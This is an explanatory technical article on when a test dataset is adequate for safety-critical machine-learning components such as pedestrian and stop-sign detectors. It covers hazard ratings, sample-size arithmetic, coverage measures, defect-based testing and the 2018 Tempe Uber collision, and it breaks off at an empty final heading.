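# When a test dataset is good enough for a safety-critical machine-learning component

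## Test datasets, safety goals and the missing definition of adequacy

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Cars, aircraft, trains and nuclear plants all contain such systems, and a growing number of these systems include a machine-learning component. To build one, engineers gather examples, and a training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match them. In vehicles, a typical machine-learning component is a neural network that finds objects in camera images.

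In a car with a pedestrian detector, a camera behind the windscreen delivers images, a neural network draws a box around each person it finds, and other software uses the boxes to decide whether to brake. The trained network and its task, finding pedestrians in camera images, together form a component of the car. Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer scores this component on a test dataset of images that the developers kept out of training and in which people have marked every pedestrian. An obvious score is the false negative rate, the share of pedestrians in the images that the detector misses.

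Suppose a pedestrian detector in a car misses 1% of the pedestrians in the test dataset. If the images don't resemble the roads where the car will drive, 1% is the wrong figure. Even if the figure is correct, it may be too high for the car as a whole, or lower than necessary. A test dataset is adequate if its results are sufficient to support a stated claim. There is no accepted definition of adequacy for trained components, although ordinary software has had workable definitions for decades.

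### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

Safety engineers accept some risk in a system they call safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines risk as a combination of the frequency and severity of a harm, and considers a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, similarly defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk (quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024).

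To arrive at something an engineer can build, analysts carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list how a function of the car can go wrong, pair each failure with the driving situations in which it could hurt someone, and rate every pair on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries, or injuries the victim may well not survive). Exposure, from E0 to E4, rates how likely the car is to be in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, rates whether the people involved, usually the driver, can still avert the harm. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, replaces the standard's lookup table with a shortcut: add the three numbers. A sum of 10 yields ASIL D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level, and sums of 9, 8 and 7 yield C, B and A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, requires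 only ordinary quality management.

For the pedestrian detector an analyst might arrive at ratings like these:

| What goes wrong | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car does not brake for a pedestrian in a town street; attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Car does not brake for a pedestrian in a town street; nobody at the wheel | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
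| Car does not brake for a pedestrian on a motorway; nobody at the wheel | S3 | E1 | C3 | 7 | ASIL A |

The motorway accident is as severe as the one in town, but its ASIL is lower because people seldom walk on motorways. The driver's attention affects the rating just as much. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) worked through the whole procedure for the US road-safety regulator. One hazard they rated was the system steering too little and letting the car leave its lane. They gave it ASIL B if the driver is paying attention and ASIL D if not.

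For each hazardous event to which they assign a level, the analysts derive a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement on the whole car. In this example, the goal is "do not hit pedestrians in the vehicle's path". The detector can also report a pedestrian who is not there, causing the car to brake hard and the car behind to run into it, so a second goal is "do not brake hard without cause". The two goals conflict because if engineers accept boxes about which the network is less confident, the car misses fewer people but brakes more often without cause.

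Engineers then turn each goal into functional safety requirements, which state what the car must do without naming any hardware, and turn those into technical safety requirements on particular pieces of hardware and software. "Do not hit pedestrians" might become "report every pedestrian on the roadway up to 40 metres ahead within half a second", and the detector would have to meet part of that requirement. Schildbach explains that each requirement inherits the highest level among its parents. Engineers may lower the level only where two elements can each satisfy the parent requirement and are sufficiently independent, as a camera and a radar might be.

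At some point in this chain, engineers need a numerical target for the detector, and the standard doesn't provide one. For random hardware faults, Schildbach reports a limit at ASIL D of 10 failures in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. This limit resembles a tolerable hazard rate, the highest hourly frequency at which people accept a given hazard. Software does not wear out or fail at random, so engineers trace its errors to mistakes in the requirements or the code and try to prevent them through a disciplined development process. A trained detector fits neither approach well. It is software, but nobody can trace its misses to a line of code, and the frequency of those misses is what matters.

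A system can behave hazardously even when nothing in it has broken. A detector that overlooks a person in a dark coat in the rain may be doing exactly what its training made it do. Engineers call the rain or the dark coat a triggering condition, a circumstance that turns a weakness of the system into hazardous behaviour. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the situation exceeds its abilities.

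*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) compares a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles with an error rate of about 0.01 per image for the best classifiers on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The second number is far larger, but the units differ. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and most single misses do no harm because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. If misses were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, but whatever hides a pedestrian in one image usually hides the same pedestrian in the next. Converting a rate per image into a rate per hour therefore requires knowing how misses cluster and how the rest of the car responds to them.

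A safety case has to connect the safety goal to the test results. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For the car, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on town streets in daylight. That claim depends on the claim that the car meets the goal about pedestrians and, further down, on the claim that the detector misses no more than some fraction of them within 40 metres. The test report is the evidence for the claim about the detector, but it supports that claim only if the test dataset was adequate, and there is no agreed rule for deciding whether it was.

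### What adequacy means for ordinary software

*Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) compares the vocabulary of software testing with that of machine learning. In ordinary software, a test case consists of input values, execution conditions and the expected result. Coverage is the share of items on a predefined list that the test cases address, and testers often require a certain level of coverage before they stop testing.

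For example, the code that turns a detector's box into a braking command might brake if the pedestrian is nearer than the stopping distance. A second condition might flash the hazard lights if the car is moving faster than 30 km/h. One test, with a near pedestrian and the car at 50 km/h, executes every statement. Branch coverage also requires each condition to be false at least once, so it needs at least one more test, such as a distant pedestrian and the car at 20 km/h. Path coverage requires every combination of outcomes, which takes four tests.

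These measures approximate how much of a program's behaviour the tests have exercised, and *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) notes that they do so whether or not the outputs are correct. Full branch coverage is useful because a branch marks a distinction that a programmer thought worth making, so testers who reach it know they have tested every such distinction, although this does not prove the program correct. When a test fails, the programmer can find the faulty line and repair it.

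Hardly any of this applies to the detector. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, whether it shows a crowd or an empty road, so a single photograph executes nearly all of the code. Researchers have proposed counting neurons instead of branches, with disputed results. The detector also lacks a detailed specification, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. In the National Academies report, training examples take the place of the written specification. No one can collect every possible image, so that specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the assumption that the detector behaves sensibly on images that fall between its examples.

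Testers of ordinary software also save effort by grouping inputs into classes and testing one input from each. This is risky with a neural network because a small change to an image can produce a large change in the output. If a detector finds one pedestrian at dusk, that is very little evidence that it will find the next.

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) concludes that conventional bug fixing is impossible for neural networks because nobody knows where in the network an answer went wrong. He is right about individual errors, but developers can still collect more images of the kind that failed and retrain the model. This often improves its results on that kind of image, but doesn't guarantee that it will get the original image right or still handle the images it handled well before.

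Jöckel and colleagues observe that testing of trained components mostly stops when the testers have run every image in the dataset. Any dataset satisfies this default rule, regardless of its size or composition.

### Three purposes that pull apart

Adequacy is hard to define partly because people use the same test images for different purposes. The National Academies committee found that formal proof does not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. It listed three purposes for testing: estimating error rates, covering the domain of operation, and detecting failures of learning. Its example of a failure of learning is a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background.

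To estimate a failure rate, testers need a representative dataset, one whose inputs occur in about the same proportions as in operation. The probability distribution of inputs in operation is called the operational profile. Wiesbrock shows how ignoring it distorts the estimate, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who happens to pick 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a colleague with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both measure correctly, but neither dataset matches the operational profile. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs, the correct figure is 90.7%.

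Covering the intended conditions requires a different dataset. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions the system is designed to operate in, such as road type, weather and time of day. Four kinds of weather, three of lighting, three distances and two kinds of clothing make 72 combinations, and a dataset with one image of each covers that list completely. The overall score on this dataset is almost meaningless, because fog at night counts as much as sunshine at noon. A representative dataset can miss rare cases. If one image in a thousand from normal driving shows a wheelchair user, a random sample of 1,000 images has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of containing none.

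Testers who want to reveal defects go looking for trouble. They fill the dataset with hard inputs and sort what they find into defect classes, meaning kinds of deviation from the specification such as a missed person or a misplaced box. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and that one pedestrian in ten appears at night. Two datasets of 1,000 pedestrians would on average give the following results:

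| Dataset | Misses by day | Misses at night | Measured false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the road: 900 by day, 100 at night | 9 | 10 | 1.9% |
| Enriched: 500 by day, 500 at night | 5 | 50 | 5.5% |

The enriched dataset yields five times as many night-time misses to study, but it overstates the failure rate in use almost threefold. A tester can correct this by weighting the day and night miss rates by their shares in use, and 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% gives 1.9% again. This works only if the tester knows the true share of night-time pedestrians and did not select night images for difficulty, for example by searching the archive for the darkest scenes.

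An average error rate can also hide a serious failure that a coverage list would expose. Goldman and Tsotsos imagine a model with a 1% error rate in a setting that tolerates 5%, but the model is perfect on 99% of the population and fails on every member of the remaining 1%. The National Academies committee goes further, arguing that the permitted error rate should vary by scenario because scenarios differ in the harm they can cause. On that view, a single average over the operational profile is the wrong target, however accurately one estimates it.

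The purposes also conflict over time. Jöckel and colleagues separate analysis, in which developers look for weak points and feed them back into training, from testing, which produces the evidence. Once developers have used a set of images to improve the model, a good score on those images is weak evidence of how the model will perform on others. A team that wants to find defects and also estimate the failure rate therefore needs two collections, and the developers must not see the second.

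### How many inputs without a failure

Of the three purposes, estimating a failure rate has the clearest mathematics. Treat each test as a trial that the detector either passes or fails, say one image with one pedestrian whom the detector must report. Let p be the failure probability that the manufacturer wants to exclude. If the detector really fails with probability p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse detector has a smaller chance still. The manufacturer accepts a small chance a of being fooled by a lucky run, and so requires

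(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ a.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(a). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p).

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(0.05) is about −2.996. Dividing this by ln(0.96), about −0.0408, gives 73.4, so excluding a failure probability of 0.04 takes 74 images without a failure. Excluding 0.001 takes 2,995 failure-free images, because ln(0.999) is about −0.0010005. For small p the number is close to 3/p, so excluding a failure probability ten times smaller takes about ten times as many images. By the same arithmetic, a tester who wants a 95% chance of including at least one example of a condition that occurs in one image in a thousand needs about 3,000 random images.

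The 95% means that a detector with a failure probability of p or higher would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the detector is good enough. The test also rejects many good detectors. One with a true failure probability of 0.01, a quarter of the 0.04 in question, passes 74 inputs without a failure only 48% of the time. Manufacturers can plan for this by allowing one failure in advance, which raises the requirement for p = 0.04 from 74 inputs to 117. They may not decide on the allowance after seeing the result, since that would raise the chance of accepting a detector that bad above the agreed 5%.

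All of this depends on assumptions about the inputs, and independence is the one that testers most easily violate without noticing. Five minutes of video at ten images a second contains 3,000 images, but they may show only a dozen pedestrians, each hundreds of times. The effective sample size in the formula is then much closer to 12 than to 3,000.

The inputs must also be representative, and the sources disagree about what is achievable. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets are almost never random samples, because collectors decide on categories and then fill each with whatever they can find online or photograph themselves. They write the expected squared error of the measured accuracy as a product of several terms, one of which reflects the correlation between an image's chance of being in the dataset and the model's chance of getting it right. If that correlation is as bad as it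 can be, the size of the dataset cancels out of the formula, so testing more images does not improve the estimate. They also calculate that one would have to test half of all possible images to come within five percentage points of the true accuracy. That figure is not convincing, because it assumes a correlation of 0.1, which by their own bound a dataset of ordinary size could never reach, and the bias of a real dataset could be anywhere from negligible to severe. They are right, however, that collecting more images in the same way leaves the bias in place and that nobody can measure the bias from the dataset alone.

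Wiesbrock has much the same worry but draws the opposite practical conclusion. He would describe the ODD as a set of classes and sample test cases from each in proportion to its probability of occurrence, arguing that any approximation of the real population is better than none. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that this works, since weighting the classes cannot remove bias in how people chose the images within each one. They accept that a nearly random sample sometimes exists, such as every X-ray that one hospital took in a year, if X-rays there change little from year to year. The nearest equivalent for a car would be a record of every pedestrian it met over some months on its intended routes, but that record would represent little beyond those routes.

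Labels also have to be correct. With p = 0.001, the detector passes only if it misses none of some 3,000 pedestrians, so one wrong label can change the result. Labelling errors can also favour the detector. A person in dark clothes at the edge of the picture is easy for both the annotator and the detector to overlook, and if the annotator draws no box, the detector's miss is not counted.

Finally, the model has to stay the same, because the 3,000 clean results apply only to the parameters that were tested, and retraining changes them. Jöckel and colleagues hold that a team whose model fails the test must build a new model and also acquire a new test dataset, because otherwise the developers could use what they had learned about the old one. To make the claim after each update, a manufacturer that updates its detector every few months would need about 3,000 new, independent and correctly labelled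 pedestrians each time, for a failure probability per image that is still very far from 10⁻⁸ per hour.

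## Stop-sign and railway-track recognition tested by defect class

Measuring a very low failure rate takes more images than most teams can collect. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, therefore propose choosing test images for the weaknesses they reveal. They try the method on two neural networks, one that recognises stop signs for a car and one that marks the railway track in pictures taken from the front of a train. They call a test dataset good if it uncovers defects in the component, and adequate if it uncovers defects in every defect class that engineers have identified as safety-critical.

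A dataset can satisfy this definition even if it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Adequacy under this definition also depends on a list of defect classes, which safety engineers have to draw up and justify.

### Defect classes in ordinary software

The approach comes from Alexander Pretschner, whose chapter *Defect-based testing* (2017) defines a good test case as one that reveals potential defects with good cost-effectiveness. Holling (2016), in *Defect-based Quality Assurance with Defect Models*, explains why "potential" matters. Older textbooks called a test good only if it found a fault, so a fault-free program would have no good tests, even though its developers would still want to test it.

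Testers begin with a defect class, such as division by zero. Suppose a car's braking software calculates the time to a collision by dividing the distance to a cyclist ahead by the speed at which the car is closing in. If the cyclist rides as fast as the car, the closing speed is zero and the program may crash. A defect model describes one instance of the class and separates the inputs that trigger it from those that don't. In this example, the triggering inputs are those with equal speeds. A fitness function then scores each test, for instance by how many errors it triggered, so that testers can keep the most revealing tests.

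This helps only if the testers guess correctly where the failures are. Holling illustrates this with a model by Weyuker and Jeng. Suppose 8 of 100 possible inputs make a program fail and the tester can run only two tests. Two random tests have a 15% chance of hitting a failure. If the tester splits the inputs into the 92 harmless ones and the 8 failing ones and tests one from each group, one test is certain to hit a failure. If one group contains 99 inputs, including all the failing ones, and the other contains a single harmless input, the chance falls to 8%, because one of the two tests must use the harmless input.

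In the cyclist example, a programmer can work out the dangerous inputs from the formula. This is often impossible even for ordinary programs, and Holling accepts that testers must then use an approximate set of failing inputs. For a neural network, testers always have to approximate. They can suspect that snow causes misses, but the network will handle some snowy images well, and many of its failures will have nothing to do with snow.

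Sahu and Carlan use "defect" for problems in both the component's output and the data. An output defect is a missed object, a report of an object that isn't there, or a box in the wrong place. A data defect is a failure to meet a data-quality target, such as when a dataset has no fog. The lack of fog in the data is a reason to test the component in fog, though the component may still work there.

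### The four steps

Engineers first choose a measure of data quality and identify the defect class it addresses. They measure the dataset and add images if it falls short of the target. They then run the component on the new images and calculate a fitness function, such as the false negative rate. If the component does worse than before, they take this as a sign that the new images are effective. They can then repeat the process with another measure.

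For example, a team whose pedestrian images include no fog would add foggy ones. If the detector misses 1% of the pedestrians in the old images and 6% in the foggy ones, the team keeps the foggy images. If it misses only 1% in the foggy ones too, the third step allows the team to leave them out. In principle, the targets follow from the safety requirements on the whole system, but Sahu and Carlan do not derive any target that way.

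They take their measures from a free toolkit described in *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018). Sahu, Vállez and colleagues had already applied it to two image-classification tasks in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (2020).

### Counting combinations of conditions

One of the toolkit's measures is k-projection coverage. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, devised it because the number of full combinations of conditions grows too fast for anyone to test them all. Experts first list the relevant conditions and the values that each can take. The tester then considers every choice of k conditions, for example every two, and counts how many of the possible combinations of their values occur somewhere in the dataset. For k = 2,

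coverage = (pairs of values in the dataset) / (pairs of values that are possible).

Take five yes/no conditions for a pedestrian detector: night, rain, glare, a partly hidden pedestrian and a dirty lens. They have 2⁵ = 32 full combinations. There are 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 ways to choose two conditions, and any two have four combinations of values (both, neither, or only one of them, in two ways), which makes 40 pairs. Every image covers ten pairs at once, and six well-chosen images cover all 40:

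| Image | Night | Rain | Glare | Partly hidden | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions with three values each have 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. In general, n conditions with v values each have vⁿ full combinations and n(n − 1)/2 × v² pairs.

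Using only six images leaves 25 of the 80 possible combinations of three values untested. None of the images shows a partly hidden pedestrian on a rainy night, so a detector that fails only when those three conditions coincide would pass. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reviews eight coverage measures of this kind, so a team that decides to count combinations still has to choose which ones to count.

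Complete coverage also depends on how engineers divide up the conditions, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out in work on models that answer questions about pictures. Suppose a team wants five kinds of weather and five kinds of lighting, each mild or severe. If it treats weather and lighting as two conditions with ten values each, 100% pair coverage takes all 100 combinations. If it treats the kind of weather, its severity, the kind of lighting and its severity as four conditions, 25 images can be enough for 100% pair coverage.

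Sahu and Carlan mention another weakness, that a single image can satisfy an item on the list, however critical the item is. They suggest checking how many images show each scenario and rebalancing the dataset. The original definition by Cheng and colleagues partly addresses this by attaching a weight to each value and multiplying the weights. If night and rain each have a weight of 3, the dataset needs nine images of rainy nights, which is still weak evidence. A team that wanted 74 images for each pair in the table, enough to exclude a miss rate of 4% if the detector misses none, would need 74 versions of each of the six images, or 444 in all.

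More recent work combines coverage with the proportions met in operation. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies the coverage objectives of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, to simulated near-collisions between aircraft. Its method first checks whether the dataset reflects the distribution of conditions in the ODD, then whether the combinations are complete. The stated reason is that adding data to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier check of the combinations. That reason is weak if the check only tests whether each combination occurs at least once, because new data cannot remove a combination. But adding rare combinations does change the proportions, so a team should check them again at the end.

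### Stop signs in snow and under attack

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB, is a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic signs. Sahu and Carlan started with a network that missed 3.33% of the stop signs, then tested it on three kinds of altered or artificial images. For two of these, they also added a runtime monitor, a program that rejects inputs on which the network behaves differently than it did in training.

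| Test images | Kind of error | Original images | New images | New images that the monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial snow | Missed stop signs | 3.33% | 32.6% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial attack | False stop signs | not reported | 25.82% | 22.5% |
| Images synthesised to fill gaps in neuron patterns | Missed stop signs | 3.33% | 98.33% | not reported |

The dataset had no snow, so they added it artificially to the photographs, and the false negative rate rose almost tenfold. (The paper's text says the rate "dropped", presumably because performance did.) This agrees with an earlier result from Cheng and colleagues, who found when presenting the toolkit that a network trained on GTSRB was robust against haze and fog but vulnerable to snow. A tester who knew that result could have chosen to test snow without measuring any coverage.

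The adversarial attack used the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether a brighter or darker value would push the network towards the wrong answer, then shifts the pixel slightly in that direction. Sahu and Carlan used an iterative version, which repeats this several times. They tried to make the network detect stop signs that weren't there, and succeeded in 25.82% of cases. A car that responds to a false stop sign may brake hard without cause, so this error can also violate a safety goal. Ordinary weather and camera noise don't produce such carefully calculated changes, though.

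The third kind of test treats every neuron as either on or off and counts pairs of neuron states, as one would count pairs of weather conditions. Sahu and Carlan produced artificial images to supply the pairs missing from the dataset, which made coverage complete. The network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in these images. For the method of producing the images, they cite the paper on *nn-dependability-kit*. That paper doesn't describe the method, but the toolkit's code repository includes an example for GTSRB.

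The monitor described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) stores the pattern of active and inactive neurons in a late layer for every training image that the trained network classifies correctly. In operation, it raises a warning if the current pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class by more than a set number of neurons. In the paper's stop-sign test, which allowed differences of up to three neurons, the monitor flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. These percentages are consistent with 11 flagged images out of 240, 6 of them misclassified, so they are rough estimates.

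In the snow test, the false negative rate of 7.9% applies only to the images that the monitor accepted. Sahu and Carlan don't report how many it rejected, but if they ran it on the same snowy images, one can calculate a minimum. Out of 1,000 snowy stop signs, the network finds 674 and misses 326. Even if the monitor rejected only misses, it would have to reject about 268 of them to bring the rate among the remaining images down to 7.9%. The rate therefore excludes at least a quarter of the snowy stop signs, and the car has not recognised those signs either. The monitor makes the car safer only if the car responds sensibly to the warning, for example by slowing down or consulting a map.

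The monitor hardly helped against the adversarial attack, and the paper reports the result inconsistently. The table gives a false positive rate of 22.5%, while the text gives a false negative rate of 22.4%. The table is probably right about the kind of error, because the attack was meant to cause false stop-sign detections. The tables also refer to a five-step process, but the text describes four steps.

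### Railway tracks in fog

RailSem19 is a collection of 8,500 pictures taken from the front of trains and trams, with labels for the objects and surfaces in them. Sahu and Carlan trained a network on 4,200 of these pictures to assign each pixel to a category, and tested it on 1,000 others.

Their score was mean intersection over union. For one category, such as track, the tester divides the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator labelled as track by the number that at least one of them did. If each labelled 100 pixels as track and they agree on 80, the union contains 120 pixels and the score is 67%. The mean over all categories was 57.68% on the original test images.

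Sahu and Carlan measured pair coverage using 20 labels, including road, human, car, vegetation and several kinds of rail. The dataset covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7%. Twenty yes/no labels should yield 760 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the smaller total. The pictures showed sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but no fog. This obvious gap did not show up in the coverage figure because fog was not among the 20 labels, and pair coverage only measures combinations of the labels that engineers list. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that they selected the labels by hand and that a real assessment would need every label relevant to the operating conditions.

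Adding artificial fog to all the test images lowered the score to 43.87%. Adding random noise to the pixels lowered the score to 4.83% according to the table and 4.93% according to the text. Both give the starting score for the noise test as 57.89%, not 57.68%. These discrepancies are too small to matter, because the network is useless with this much noise whichever figure is correct.

It is much less clear how dangerous the drop in score in fog would be. Because the score is an average over categories, it can fall when the network confuses sky with vegetation, even if it still marks the rails correctly. A safety engineer would need the results for the track alone, and preferably for the part of the track within the train's braking distance.

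### What a drop in the score shows

Sahu and Carlan define a critical scenario as one in which the component's poor performance causes the system to violate a safety goal. They treat a worse score on new data as evidence that the data contain such scenarios, but a worse score is not enough to show this. The network would miss nearly all the stop signs in a batch of completely black photographs labelled "stop sign", and even a good network would do badly on speed-limit signs mislabelled as stop signs. Both batches would easily pass the third step.

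The 98.33% figure is open to this objection because Sahu and Carlan don't report whether a person could still recognise the stop signs in the synthesised images. If nobody could, the network's answers were not really mistakes. The snow result is better evidence because the photographs differed only in the added snow, which must therefore have caused the extra misses. *M$^3$-Test* uses a similar control, counting failures only on requests that the model handled correctly before the change. In the snow test, the network may still have missed signs because of the way the software draws snow. A team could find out by photographing stop signs in real snow and comparing the miss rates.

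A realistic failure can still be harmless if the car recognises the stop sign in a later picture, early enough to brake. To decide whether snow is safety-critical for this car, engineers would need to know how often it snows in the ODD and whether the misses come in long runs. Sahu and Carlan do only a little of this analysis, noting that missing a stop sign may cause a more severe accident than detecting one that isn't there.

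They say they used artificial images because they lacked the resources to collect real ones, and they leave it to further research whether synthetic test data are acceptable at all. They also want engineers to check that an adversarial input could occur in the ODD, and to filter the combinations that a coverage tool suggests, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. Without these checks, step three of the method cannot distinguish a dangerous scenario from a meaningless picture, but neither experiment includes any of them.

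The third step can also discard useful evidence. If a detector works well in real fog, its score doesn't fall, and the team may leave out the foggy images even though they are the only evidence that it works there. Taken literally, the definition of adequacy has the same flaw that Holling found in the old definition of a good test, because a component without defects could never have an adequate dataset. A better requirement is that the dataset would uncover a defect if the component had one. A drop in the current model's score is then no longer the right criterion. Instead, a team could adapt Holling's formal model of a fault, which starts from a correct program and inserts a fault of a known class. For example, the team could train a second network without any snowy images and check that the test dataset exposes its weakness.

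### Who completes the list

Nobody guarantees that the list of defect classes is complete. This is a minor problem for the component's output, because a detector can go wrong in only a few basic ways, but the list of conditions that might cause those errors is open-ended. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can enumerate every driving situation and asks for test cases that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) likewise requires a well-defined and validated ODD before anyone samples data from it. Both requirements rely on the people who write the design or the ODD to identify the relevant conditions, and they can also miss one, such as fog.

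The same question arises for *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which builds a safety case for a driverless regional train by showing that each item on a list of concerns is absent. For ordinary software, such lists can draw on long experience, and a field study by Holling found that the same defects recur across projects, companies and industries. Sahu and Carlan instead derive their data defects from measures researchers have already proposed, so their list is unlikely to include a weakness that no published measure addresses.

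Sahu and Carlan have three replies. The first is the runtime monitor, which is meant to catch inputs from defect classes that nobody thought of. It catches unfamiliar neuron patterns, but a network can make a mistake while its neurons form a familiar pattern, and most of the successful adversarial images seem to have passed the monitor. Sahu and Carlan also suggest using the failures that get past the monitor to measure the remaining risk. But during operation no human label shows that the network has failed, so someone would have to review recordings to count these failures.

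They also expect teams to keep collecting test data while the system is in use, adding situations that nobody considered during design. This is sensible, but it means people on the road may encounter a situation missing from the test data before the engineers do.

Finally, they want a safety argument to justify the choice of measures. Their paper includes a diagram that assigns measures to the stages of development, but they leave a larger case study and a full argument that a dataset is adequate to future work. They do not appear to have published either by October 2026. Their method does not cover how to select measures, and they remark that in practice developers use the ones they have tools for or experience with. Safety engineers also have to decide which defect classes are safety-critical, and the method gives them no procedure for this.

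## The 2018 Tempe collision and the choice of safety-critical error classes

Sahu and Carlan require tests in every safety-critical defect class, but leave engineers to decide which classes those are. Sometimes engineers can learn this from an accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software predicted her path wrongly until it was too late to stop.

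### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct its approach to the pedestrian in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was driving itself at about 72 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. After the first detection by radar, the system's labels for the pedestrian came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

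| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
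| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 63 km/h |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label determined a typical goal, so the software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. The earlier positions gave a speed and a direction. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label then stayed the same, the software predicted travel along the lane. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, so both predictions were wrong.

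The NTSB attributes this to a design that made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. However, it also reports that the software could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

Even after the software detected the emergency, it did not brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the car still could not avoid the collision after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

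Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency.

### What a detection score would have recorded

Suppose a tester had scored the software on a recording of this approach. If the tester checked only whether the software reported an object where there was a person, Herzberg would count as detected from 5.6 seconds before impact. If the tester also compared labels, she would count as a missed pedestrian throughout, but so would a person whom the software steadily labelled "bicycle" and whose path it predicted correctly. Both scores are calculated separately for each moment, so neither can show that the software kept discarding her earlier positions.

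Several other measures would have exposed the fault. A tester could count how often the label changes while the software follows one object, or compare the predicted position with the true position two seconds later. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 metres in that time, most of a lane's width, so a prediction that she will stand still is badly wrong. The tester could also measure the time from the first detection to the first predicted conflict, which in Tempe was more than four seconds. A closed-loop test, in which the software's outputs control a simulated car, would have ended in a collision.

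All of these tests require a case in which someone, preferably with a bicycle, crosses away from a crosswalk, and Uber's experience on the road gave little reason to expect one. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Since September 2016 they had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The test car had not hit a pedestrian in any of them. Rear-end crashes have many causes, but an engineer who ranked error classes by this record would have worried about needless braking, the problem that the one-second delay addressed.

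### The operator and the missing backup

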